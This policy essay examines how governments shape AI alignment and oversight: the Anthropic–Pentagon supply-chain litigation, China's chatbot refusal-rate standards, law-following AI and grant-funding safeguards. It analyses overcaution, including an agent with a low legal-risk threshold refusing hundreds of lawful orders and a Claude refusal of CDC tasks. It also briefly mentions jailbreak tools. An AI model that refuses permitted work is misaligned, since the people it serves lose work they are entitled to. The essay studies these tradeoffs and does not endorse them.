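In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it and denied it a fair process before acting. The statute in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that this description did not fit Anthropic. She also found that the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model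 once the Pentagon was running it.

The other statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, under the holding, such training counts as manipulation whatever the supplier's motive.

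By the time of the appeal, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Lin, by contrast, had noted that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it, and that the government had not explained in its file why those tests would miss a problem. One of the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix it.

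Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage and deception, and warned that the ruling would let the government give the same label to any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the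 executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, Anthropic has a permanent injunction in California, but a designation against it remains in force in Washington, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth appealed to democratic authority, writing that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". He accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Michael made the same point after the appeals ruling, welcoming the fact that no company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

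Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects on practical grounds to the operational uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government. The appeals court took this concern seriously. Michael had testified that Anthropic's leaders once suggested the Pentagon could telephone them for an exception to a limit. A commander whose system has just refused to fire would have little time to call.

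Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued partly from Anthropic's testing, which had convinced the company that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that an AI used for surveillance might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

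That offer addresses much of the complaint about a veto, since the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. Lin agreed that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but she objected to the additional punishment, which went well beyond ending a contract.

The democratic argument is strongest when a legislature sets the limits, but Congress did not write the rule Hegseth was enforcing. Under "all lawful uses", the department is the first to judge what is lawful, and a court can correct that judgement only if it hears about the use.

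### China's test questions

China's government regulates what chatbots offered to the general public can say, including chatbots it doesn't buy. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The measures don't cover research or internal use.

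In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that sets numerical standards for complying with the rule. Developers compile three banks of test questions, and testers draw random samples from each.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
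| Acceptable answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A chatbot may answer no more than 15 questions in a sample of 300 forbidden ones. The third test stops a developer from passing by making the chatbot refuse everything. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the chatbot has to talk about politics. The first test checks that it does so acceptably.

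Censorship is only part of this. The first bank covers 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, invasion of privacy and theft of trade secrets. Even the category for core socialist values covers terrorism and pornography as well as threats to the state. A Chinese parent and a Chinese censor would both want some of these refusals, which is the dual-use problem that Ball and Hackemann describe.

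The rules are good evidence that the Chinese state wants models to put its political limits above the wishes of users and developers, but poor evidence about its research grants. State bodies such as the National Natural Science Foundation of China fund AI research, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes work on AI safety, but little is reliably known about how much of the money goes to alignment or on what conditions. Saying that the test questions shape what alignment researchers in China study would be a guess, because there is no Chinese equivalent of the AI Forge challenges to read.

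### Ideological neutrality in American federal AI

The United States also has a political rule for AI, though a much narrower one. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Models should be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and neutral, which means they should not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of such a dogma. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

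A Chinese company whose chatbot fails its assessment cannot lawfully offer it to the public. An American company that ignores the neutrality order may lose federal contracts and may have to pay for removing its model, but it can still sell the model to other customers. The order states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI works in the private market. It sets no quota of refusals and allows exceptions for national security systems.

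Still, a president's definition of neutrality is not neutral if its example of dogma is one side's ideas. A supplier that depends on federal sales might make its model avoid answers about race or sex that officials could dislike, even accurate ones. It might then sell the cautious version to the public too, because running separate models costs money. Nobody has shown that this has happened.

The order could help overseers because it lets suppliers meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results to the agency. If the benefits ministry in the earlier example had to obtain such documents before buying its system, a court could later demand them from the ministry without the supplier's cooperation. The documents would show how the supplier had set up the model, but not what instructions the ministry gave it afterwards.

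### AI that puts the law above its user

The Pentagon wanted its own reading of the law to be the only limit on Claude, and Anthropic wanted two limits of its own. *Law-Following AI: Designing AI Agents to Obey Human Laws* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) describes a third possibility, in which the model itself refuses to break the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to be loyal to their users only within the law. They start from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Under that law, an employee who commits fraud on a manager's orders is still guilty of fraud. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an assessment of the proposal, explains their concern that if agents had no legal duties of their own, the people they work for could profit from harm while avoiding responsibility for it.

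O'Keefe and colleagues focus their proposal on high-stakes settings, above all government, and on a broad set of important laws, such as the core of constitutional and criminal law. They do not expect an AI to enforce every regulation. They think it is no longer necessary to translate a few laws into computer code, as earlier scholars imagined, because current models can read statutes and judgments in ordinary language and reason about them.

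An AI that follows the law protects people only as well as the law does, and legislatures can change the law. A law-following chatbot in China would refuse to answer the questions that the Chinese state wants it to refuse.

### An order to track protesters

Suppose the head of an American police agency tells an AI agent to get thirty days of location records from a phone company for 2,000 people who attended a protest. The agency has no warrant and suspects none of them of a crime.

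A law-following agent would first look for the law that applies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of cellphone location records. The agent would then check the facts, including whether an emergency might excuse the lack of a warrant. Finding no emergency, it would conclude that a court would almost certainly rule the search unlawful. It would refuse, give its reason and keep a record of the order. It could still offer to help the agency apply for a warrant for the records of anyone the agency had grounds to suspect.

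Suppose the agency head instead tells the agent to buy similar records from a data broker. *Carpenter* did not deal with purchases, and the agent estimates a 30% chance that a court would forbid this one. If its designers told it to refuse only when a violation is more likely than not, it would go ahead. Across 1,000 such orders, assuming the estimates were accurate, it would carry out about 300 unlawful ones. If the designers set the threshold at 20%, it would refuse all 1,000, including about 700 lawful ones, and the agency would probably replace it. A better-designed agent might pause in such cases and refer the question to a judge, but that works only if a court has agreed to answer.

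The law may also fail to cover old practices that AI makes more dangerous. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when people do them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. A detective reading public posts about a protest does little harm, but if a million agents read everyone's posts, the result could be mass surveillance without any of them breaking a law. The paper also notes that many offences require a guilty state of mind, which is hard to apply to software. An agent might not recognise its own conduct as an offence if the statute requires human intention.

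The hardest case is one in which the executive changes its interpretation of the law. Suppose the attorney general issues a secret opinion that the protest threatens national security and that no warrant is needed. Under Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed in February 2025, the president's and attorney general's opinions on questions of law are "controlling" for federal employees in their official work. If designers applied the same rule to AI agents, the agent that had just refused would now comply, even though the opinion would not have made the order any more lawful.

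Something similar happened after the September 11 attacks, when President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some communications without court orders. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote legal opinions supporting it. In 2004 other Justice Department officials found serious flaws in his analysis, and the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify the programme as lawful. Bush renewed it anyway, then changed it after Comey and others prepared to resign. An AI that treated Yoo's opinions as the law would have had no reason to object, and it could not have threatened to resign.

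Designers could instead have the agent rank court rulings and the text of statutes above the executive's opinions, which it would treat as one side's argument. This would protect the protesters better, but it would also let a model trained by a private company overrule the attorney general, which is close to what Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting. Legislatures could weaken that objection by setting the order of priority themselves and giving the agency a fast appeal to a judge.

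The September ruling makes law-following AI riskier to sell to the American government. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, training it to refuse illegal orders might count too. The D.C. Circuit did not consider that question, and officials would still have to show that exclusion was necessary for national security. But a supplier whose model rejected the attorney general's opinion on the protesters would have reason to worry about being excluded next.

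### From buying to funding

A department's demands on its suppliers are fairly strong evidence of what its leaders want from AI. The Pentagon gave up a model that Hegseth said had "exquisite capabilities" rather than accept two limits, so its preference for command was real. These demands are weaker evidence about the department's research grants, which other people may award for other reasons.

The connection is closest for AI Forge. DARPA is a Pentagon agency under the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael held while he negotiated with Anthropic. It held its planning workshop for the programme in January 2026, the same month Hegseth made "any lawful use" standard. The programme repeatedly refers to "operator intent" and does not mention unlawful orders, as one would expect if the same preference had shaped both the programme and Hegseth's policy.

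They are also what one would expect from engineers who were thinking about malfunctions and had never heard of the contract dispute. DARPA, which is part of the same department, funded CLARA, with its checkable proofs, and AI Forge calls for records that a court could use against the Pentagon. The American government also does not act with a single purpose. While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, White House officials were discussing collaboration with the company, and the NSA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model.

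The dispute is less informative about NSF, which has its own mission and only co-leads AI Forge, and almost uninformative about UK AISI. Grant records could be better evidence. If DARPA rejected a strong proposal for AI that refuses unlawful orders, and reviewers had written that operators would not want it, that would link the Pentagon's buying policy to its research far more directly than any contract clause. If DARPA funded such a proposal, that would be good evidence against the link.

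## Safeguards in choosing what and whom to fund

Before awarding money, a funder can set some aside for overseers' tools, let applicants choose their topics, change the selection criteria, invite different people onto the review panel, or rule out military work. Governments have tried most of these safeguards in other sciences, so there is some record of what they achieved and how they can fail.

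### A reserved share

The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, was the first American science programme to spend part of its federal budget on studying its own effects on society. James Watson, the project's first director at NIH, announced the idea in 1988. The resulting programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) funds research on problems such as genetic discrimination by insurers. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that ELSI began with 3% of the genome centre's budget and reached 5% in 1991. Congress set the share at "not less than 5 percent" by law in 1993.

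The legal minimum has protected ELSI funding well. From 2018 to 2021 the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the centre's successor, gave ELSI between 5.1% and 5.4% of its grant budget each year, so the minimum also worked as a rough maximum. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) puts the share at $23.53 million in 2023. In May 2026, NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) proposed continuing the grants with only minor changes to the call. Other countries copied the idea. In 2001 the Dutch government earmarked about €7.6 million for similar work, which was 4% of a €189 million total.

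Early critics complained that the programme changed little. Hanna (1995), in *Society's Choices*, argued that ELSI had no authority over policy and no clear way of getting its findings to policymakers. Her main example was a test for carriers of cystic fibrosis. In late 1991 eight institutions received a total of $1 million to study how doctors should offer the test. Congress's research office published a report on it in August 1992, and by early 1993 the test had become much cheaper and most of the argument was over. Hanna expected the studies to add little to the policy debate.

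The ELSI programme did affect policy. Boyer and McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, write that its studies supplied the basis for 1997 recommendations on cystic fibrosis screening, which professional bodies then used in their guidelines for doctors. Boyer and McEwen used to direct the programme, so they have some interest in defending it. But Dolan and colleagues also credit ELSI research with helping to bring about the 2008 law against genetic discrimination, and with informing the Supreme Court case that Myriad Genetics lost over gene patents. However, the discrimination law came 18 years after the first grants, and a ministry could replace its AI system several times in that period.

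Reserving money did not make the researchers independent. Lori Andrews, who chaired the programme's working group, reported that Watson had once said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". In 1996 Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned, accusing the centre of interfering with the group's budget and positions. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy had limits. The other members resigned after an outside review recommended restructuring the group.

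Congress set the amount of money but left the genome centre in charge of the people who helped decide how to spend it. A share of funding reserved for AI oversight would be safer if a national auditor or a civilian research council chose the projects.

### What 5% could buy

Five per cent of the Alignment Project's £27 million is £1.35 million, enough for three grants at the fund's average of £450,000. The same share of AI Forge's $40 million would be $2 million, enough for one project at the first cycle's maximum of $1.5 million and a smaller one. Unlike ELSI's money, these sums would not create a new field, but they could pay for some useful tools.

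Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) lists work that would help people check a government that relies on AI. One example is audit technology, which is software that reads the records AI systems leave and flags suspicious behaviour. Forethought thinks AI is in principle much easier to audit than people are, because it reasons in writing and creates records automatically. One grant could pay for a tool that compares all of a benefits ministry's refusals over a year and shows whether one district fared worse than the others.

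Another grant could pay for tests of how a model behaves when it works for a government. Forethought wants tests of lawfulness, resistance to manipulation and non-sycophancy, which means not just telling superiors what they want to hear. A test of lawfulness might give a model 100 unlawful orders and 100 lawful ones that look similar. Testers would count the unlawful orders it obeyed and also the lawful ones it refused, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A parliamentary committee could run this test on any publicly available model without the ministry's consent.

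The third grant could fund a public tracker of government AI. Forethought suggests automatically collecting executive orders, agency directives and purchasing decisions, and making systematic freedom of information requests for contracts and usage logs. The tracker would need little new science, so an alignment fund might consider it out of scope, but it would show auditors which systems to examine.

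Research grants cannot provide everything on the list. Forethought also wants laws that require agencies to log their use of AI and laws that let national security whistleblowers talk to Congress. It wants the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to have more capacity to examine military and intelligence systems. A tool for reading logs is useless if an agency keeps none, so the reserved share would achieve much more in a country that already requires logs.

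### Topics that applicants propose

A funder can also let researchers choose their own topics, which allows them to raise problems that officials have missed or would prefer to ignore. In the Air Force study, companies did better with open topics than with agency-set ones. In 2020, 68% of ELSI's $22 million went to studies that researchers had proposed themselves.

Boyer and McEwen recall that some of those proposals, for projects on genetic enhancement and inheritable changes to human DNA, seemed fanciful to some people at the time, but the projects now inform the debate over regulating gene editing. An official listing urgent topics in the early 1990s would probably have left them out.

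Letting applicants choose their own topics favours people who know how to apply for grants. Hanna notes that almost $900,000 of ELSI's first funding went to eight white men, all specialists in genetics and ethics, for projects with very similar titles. She thought this approach could shield long-term research from politics but was a poor way to set a policy agenda. Someone wrongly refused benefits may understand the system's faults better than any professor, but is unlikely to submit a research proposal.

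NSF is moving towards broader calls. In February 2026 it said it would cut its funding calls from more than 200 to 100 or fewer, according to Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026). The Alignment Project was already fairly open. The AI Security Institute told an applicant that the fund was open to innovative topics relevant to AI safety as well as the listed priority areas. It published this answer four weeks before the deadline, when many teams had probably already chosen a subject.

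Applicants may still propose whatever they think the funder likes, as scholars could under Minerva. A funder could reduce this problem by letting teams study any topic, as long as a court, auditor or journalist could use the result. AI Forge could also let each university submit a second proposal of this kind, so that a project for auditors would not have to compete inside the university with one for the armed forces.

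### Asking who gains power

None of the Alignment Project's five criteria concerns who gains power from the research. NSF's experience shows what might happen if a funder added such a criterion. Its reviewers judge what a proposal would add to its field ("intellectual merit") and how it would benefit society ("broader impacts"). The law requires NSF to consider broader impacts, according to the American Institute of Physics.

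In a survey by NSF's governing body, the National Science Board (2025), 61% of NSF staff said they gave more weight to intellectual merit than to broader impacts, 34% weighed the two criteria equally, and 5% gave more weight to broader impacts. Almost all (96%) found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53% said the same of broader impacts. Reviewers would probably find it even harder to decide whether a project was "good for democracy".

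Factual questions would work better. A funder could ask applicants who will be able to use the result, what a court or auditor would need to use it too, and what those users could do to other people with it. Reviewers can check the answers against the research plan. A team improving a training method could truthfully answer that only AI developers will use the result, and still deserve a grant.

For that reason, reviewers should not reject a proposal on this criterion alone. A strict rule about overseers would exclude work that protects claimants' medical records from thieves. They could instead use the answers to choose between proposals of similar quality.

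Governments can also change what a criterion means. In 2025 NSF revised its broader impacts priorities to match the Trump administration's, according to UC Davis' *NSF Update*. The National Science Board proposed renaming the criterion "Societal Benefits" and counted national security and economic competitiveness among them. Under that definition, a tool that gave commanders tighter control of AI could score very well. The government then reportedly decided to dismiss the board, according to *New statement from the American Society of Civil Engineers*.

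A legislature could make the criterion harder to redirect by writing the exact questions into law. The funder could also publish the winning applicants' answers so outsiders could see whether reviewers took them seriously.

### Who sits on the panel

Funders could add civil liberties lawyers and public auditors to their panels, who are more likely to notice when a proposal gives an operator power that nobody can check. The ELSI working group drew its seven members from genetics, law and ethics, and this narrow panel largely overlooked patents and scientists' financial conflicts of interest. A dispute over patents later contributed to Watson's resignation. Several members told Hanna that the group missed these issues partly because it lacked diversity, although they had also assumed that other staff were handling commercial matters.

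Outsiders can change a project if they join early enough. ELSI researchers advised the HapMap Project, which studied how DNA varies between populations. They insisted that it consult the communities whose members would give samples, and they influenced which populations it included and how it labelled them. Boyer and McEwen say this slowed the work and frustrated some geneticists, but helped protect the project from accusations of exploiting the people it studied.

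An auditor on the Alignment Project's independent panel would have seen only the shortlisted proposals. She would have had more influence by helping to write the call for proposals and sort the initial 800. AI Forge could include auditors without giving them security clearances, because the research it funds is supposed to be publishable. One auditor on a panel of ten can still be outvoted every time, so the funder might let the outside members award the reserved share of the funding themselves.

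Officials can also overrule a panel after it has finished. Jennifer Troyer, who oversaw grants at NHGRI until the end of 2025, said that awards she had signed were stopped because the health department, the White House or its budget office had found them unacceptable. These grants had already passed peer review. In early July 2026, NIH was about 42 days behind its usual pace in committing its money, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). Troyer gave the extra review as one reason for the delay.

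In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed new rules for all federal grants. R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access, disallows grant funds to pay for it* describes a draft NSF policy, written to fit those rules, as part of a wider effort to increase political oversight. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that NSF dropped its plan to follow the proposal in November, but only for now. Having an auditor on the panel offers little protection if an official can quietly stop the grant she voted for.

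### Civil use only

The European Union has used a simpler rule. It set up Horizon Europe, its main research programme for 2021 to 2027, to focus exclusively on civil applications. This gives universities a large source of money without requiring them to show that their work has military value.

The EU may soon abandon this approach. In July 2025 the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said the next programme would be "open to dual use by default", meaning it could fund work with both civil and military uses. Science|Business reported that she argued the division between the two is often artificial. The change would apply to a budget that the Commission wants to double to €175 billion.

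National research ministers accepted dual-use projects that September but wanted conditions and limits, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. A few weeks later, members of the European Parliament raised concerns about dual use. ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents national governments, agreed in June 2026 on a partial position for its negotiations with Parliament. The civil rule could therefore still survive in some form.

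The Council would make "dual-use by design" a principle for the whole programme. EUA, an association of European universities, objects that this would spread military considerations well beyond the calls meant for them. It wants separate, clearly labelled dual-use calls with strong safeguards. Labelling would also let anyone studying state influence compare what researchers propose under each kind of call.

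A civil-use rule, however, is a poor substitute for accountability. It protects researchers from dependence on the military better than it protects citizens from the state. Benefits ministries, tax agencies and most police forces are civil bodies, so a project that helped one of them watch citizens could satisfy the rule. The rule would also exclude some defence research that courts could use, such as the tamper-evident records DARPA wants.

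### Rewriting an AI Forge challenge

A funder can sometimes make research more useful to overseers by changing a few sentences in its call. Take the AI Forge challenge on "verifiable accountability", in which DARPA asks for records that operators can use to trace the cause of a failure. A version for overseers might read:

> When an AI system causes harm after many interactions, how can a court or an outside inspector find out why without relying on the organisation that runs it? Teams should develop tools that record the system's actions and every instruction its operators give it, and that reveal any later change to the record. An outside expert must be able to verify the record and repeat the analysis on separate equipment, without access to the model's internals. Operators should be able to use the same tools to correct faults. Each team will demonstrate its tools on a staged case in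 which an operator's instruction caused the harm.

This wording keeps DARPA's technical problem but adds the operator's instructions to the possible causes of failure. Under the original wording, a team could succeed with a tool that traced every failure to a fault in the system. Without the staged case, a team could mention courts in its proposal and then build what it would have built anyway.

With either version, the judge in the benefits case would still need a legal right to the record, so the answer to the consent test remains "depends on access".

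The armed forces could reasonably object that a full record of a commander's instructions would be very valuable to an enemy. The funding call could therefore require the record to be encrypted and allow an inspector with the right clearance to open only the part relevant to a complaint.

DARPA would not need a new law to make the change, and could add inspectors the next time it revises its challenges.

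### Cost, delay and mission

Applying for grants already takes a lot of work. According to R&D World, NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and estimates that each takes 120 hours, or about 5.2 million hours in total. If questions about power added two hours to each proposal, applicants would spend another 86,000 hours a year. The Alignment Project could have limited the extra work to about 200 hours by asking only its 101 shortlisted teams.

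Reserving a share of the fund has a bigger downside because it displaces other research. Three grants for overseers' tools would have meant about three fewer alignment projects out of 60, and one of those might have found a way to stop an AI from escaping its developer's control. Some geneticists resented ELSI for the same reason. Reserving 5% is probably reasonable, given how little the alignment fund otherwise offers courts and auditors, but the case for 50% would be much weaker.

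Delay is a more serious problem in AI than it was in genetics. Auditors who join a panel only after the call has closed may hold up grants without improving them, but they could help write the call beforehand. The cystic fibrosis studies also suggest starting work on oversight at the same time as the main research, because waiting until agencies have bought their systems would leave auditors several years behind. Forethought accepts that some of its proposed rules could slow governments' adoption of AI, and takes seriously the risk that a democracy could fall behind foreign rivals. That concern applies more to limits on what agencies may use than to research grants, which need not delay any purchase.

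Officials may also object that building tools for courts is not their agency's job. DARPA's staff know what a commander needs but may be poor judges of what would help a magistrate. Critics of ELSI raised a related objection, comparing its placement inside the genome agency to a fox guarding the chicken coop. Both objections support having a different body run the reserved share. For AI Forge, that could be NSF, whose founding law covers the nation's "health, prosperity, and welfare" as well as its defence. In Britain, UKRI, which has already led the evaluation of UK AISI's Systemic Safety grants, could do the same for a future alignment fund.

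## Safeguards in grant terms and in oversight of the funder

Reserved shares and mixed panels affect which projects get money, but the public's later gains from those projects depend on the contracts researchers sign and on who can oversee the funder.

### The Alignment Project's contract

DSIT, the British government department that includes UK AISI, has published its standard contract for the Alignment Project grants that it funds. The fund's other backers may set different terms. UK AISI told applicants that the terms were typically not negotiable.

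It also told them that it would decide any limits on publication case by case, depending on the project and who was paying. Companies that took venture capital through the fund instead of a grant could face extra limits on commercial or sensitive information. A team that expected to publish was supposed to check with its research sponsor, so it could spend weeks on a proposal without knowing whether it would be allowed to publish the results.

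Under the grant contract, researchers do not need DSIT's approval to publish their own findings, and they may spend the grant on publishing them and on giving evidence to parliamentary committees. But the contract does not guarantee a right to publish, and DSIT could use other clauses against a team that embarrassed it.

If anyone employed by the recipient brings DSIT into disrepute, DSIT can stop paying and demand the whole grant back. If a university team found that DSIT had bought a biased AI system, the university's lawyers would have to consider this clause before the team published. DSIT probably did not write the clause with such a paper in mind, and a court might refuse to apply it. DSIT can also end any grant on 30 working days' notice, about six weeks, without giving a reason.

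### Who may use a funded tool

Researchers own what they create with the grant. In return, DSIT gets a free, permanent, worldwide licence to use the work and to pass it on. The stated purpose is "supporting other projects", a phrase the contract does not define. DSIT may publish the work or sell products based on it "for use by any person", and the licence does not rule out any use.

Suppose a team builds software that searches an AI system's records for unusual patterns. DSIT could give the software to the National Audit Office (NAO), the auditor that reports to Parliament, to check whether the benefits ministry treats one district more harshly than others. DSIT could also give it to the ministry itself, the armed forces, a foreign government or a company. A police force could adapt it to search people's messages, and the researchers could not withdraw the software's licence.

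Grant recipients would keep some control over their software. Because DSIT's licence is not exclusive, they could give the software to a court's expert or a newspaper without asking DSIT. The licence also does not cover anything they wrote before the grant, so if the new tool cannot run without their older code, DSIT has to ask for that code separately.

### A right to publish, with a deadline for objections

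A better contract would let researchers publish by default and give the government a short time to object on security grounds. For example, the team might send its paper to the funder 30 days before publication. Reviewers could ask the team to remove a passage, explaining why in writing, and could extend the review once by another 30 days. If they did not reply, the team could publish. If the team submitted a paper on 1 March, it could publish by 30 April at the latest, unless the government formally classified the paper.

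If the team discovered a sentence that made the benefits ministry's system approve any claim, the funder would have a good reason to withhold the sentence until the ministry fixed the fault, but not to hide that the fault existed. The contract should rule out embarrassment and lost sales as grounds for delaying publication. Someone outside the department should hear appeals, since the officials reviewing the paper may work for the minister it criticises.

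Some faults take longer than 60 days to fix. In those cases, officials would have to either classify the passage or allow its publication. Because classification follows a formal procedure, they would be less likely to use it just to avoid bad publicity.

American universities would need to word such a clause carefully. According to Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, US export controls on technology with both civil and military uses generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish, unless they have accepted security or commercial restrictions on it. The team might lose this exemption if the clause let the funder block a paper, and the university could then need a government licence before sharing the work with a foreign student. A review that expires automatically seems less risky.

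### The 1985 directive and AI Forge

The United States has had a default rule in favour of publication since 1985, when President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). His officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology, but a National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open science contributed little to this transfer.

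The directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covers fundamental research, the normally publishable kind that AI Forge requires. Its policy is that the results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency can classify the research, either before awarding a grant or during a periodic review, and Congress can restrict it by statute. Otherwise, agencies may not limit how federally funded researchers conduct or report it, even if an official dislikes a paper.

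At the time, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum left a loophole. The rule has nonetheless lasted. As national security adviser, Rice (2001) confirmed in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* that it remained in force, and the Pentagon has reaffirmed it in a memorandum reprinted in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

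Recent American rules have mostly restricted whom researchers may work with. Congress bars the Pentagon from funding fundamental research that a university does with any of 130 listed foreign institutions, most of them Chinese, unless an official grants a waiver. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) describes how the department acted on its wider concerns about foreign partners that August. In July, NSF announced its own ban on working with restricted organisations, according to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026). Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) reported that the White House has asked for "novel security solutions" to protect research, so more rules may follow.

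Under DARPA's standing terms for research grants, the agency does not expect to restrict publication of fundamental research. The defence-led programme's written terms therefore protect publication better than those of the British civilian fund, which promised only to decide case by case.

That protection has a large gap, because the government has "sole discretion" to decide whether a project counts as fundamental. If officials decide it does not, the researchers must change their plan or accept restrictions. Riverside Research, which negotiates AI Forge's contracts, may also use different terms. In June 2026 DARPA asked universities whether they could handle controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts but does not classify. It also asked which contract terms, such as publication restrictions, kept them from signing quickly. The questions suggest that some AI Forge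 work could come with restrictions, though DARPA may only have wanted to know what universities could do.

### Could a licence forbid domestic surveillance?

A university could ask for a clause that bans anyone from using its software to monitor people without a warrant. DSIT would have to accept the ban and impose it on every department or company that later received the software.

A university that asks for a ban on surveillance uses might lose the grant. In a separate call for proposals, DARPA tells reviewers to consider whether restrictions on intellectual property would significantly hinder the government's ability to use the technology, and such a ban could do so. AI Forge also prefers open-source licences, which by the usual definition cannot exclude any field of use.

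Enforcing the ban would be even harder, because the university would first have to find out about surveillance that the agency was probably keeping secret. Forethought points out that even AI companies are badly placed to police what governments do with their models, partly because contracts often require them to keep no data. A university that had handed over a copy of its software would usually know less than those companies do.

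The university would then have to sue the government that funds it. In the United States, the owner of a patent or copyright can generally claim money when the federal government uses the work without permission, but cannot get a court order to stop it. The university might win a payment while the surveillance continued. It might also be deterred by the example of Anthropic, which the Pentagon labelled a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on a similar ban.

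The people under surveillance have the strongest reason to sue, but they are not parties to the licence. English law lets a contract give enforceable rights to someone who did not sign it, so DSIT and the university could name a civil liberties group that can enforce the licence. DSIT would have to agree, and few departments would willingly give another group the right to sue them.

Even a perfectly enforced clause would cover only one tool, and the police could buy another, whereas a statute against warrantless surveillance applies whichever software they use. The clause could still serve as a warning, since an official who had to sign it before passing the software to a police force might ask a lawyer whether the plan was legal.

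### Releasing the work to everyone

Researchers can instead release their software for anyone to use. Courts then have the same access as ministries, but so do foreign governments and criminals. DSIT's licence already gives the British state access, so open release mainly changes what everyone else can do. Open release of tools that check AI systems usually helps overseers more than controllers.

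The argument is at least as strong for AI Forge, where government use is the aim. The people who shared Marge's *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026) on LessWrong hoped the programme would get alignment research "deployed into government and military applications". The agencies will have the tools whether or not the code is open, so keeping it closed would mostly keep it from their critics.

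Some tools are too dangerous to release. Software that jailbreaks many models would help criminals far more than judges, and software that guesses people's politics from their messages would help foreign secret police. Open release also lets a ministry adjust its system until the auditor's published tool finds nothing wrong, without treating claimants any better. The auditor can reduce this risk by running the public software on secret test cases.

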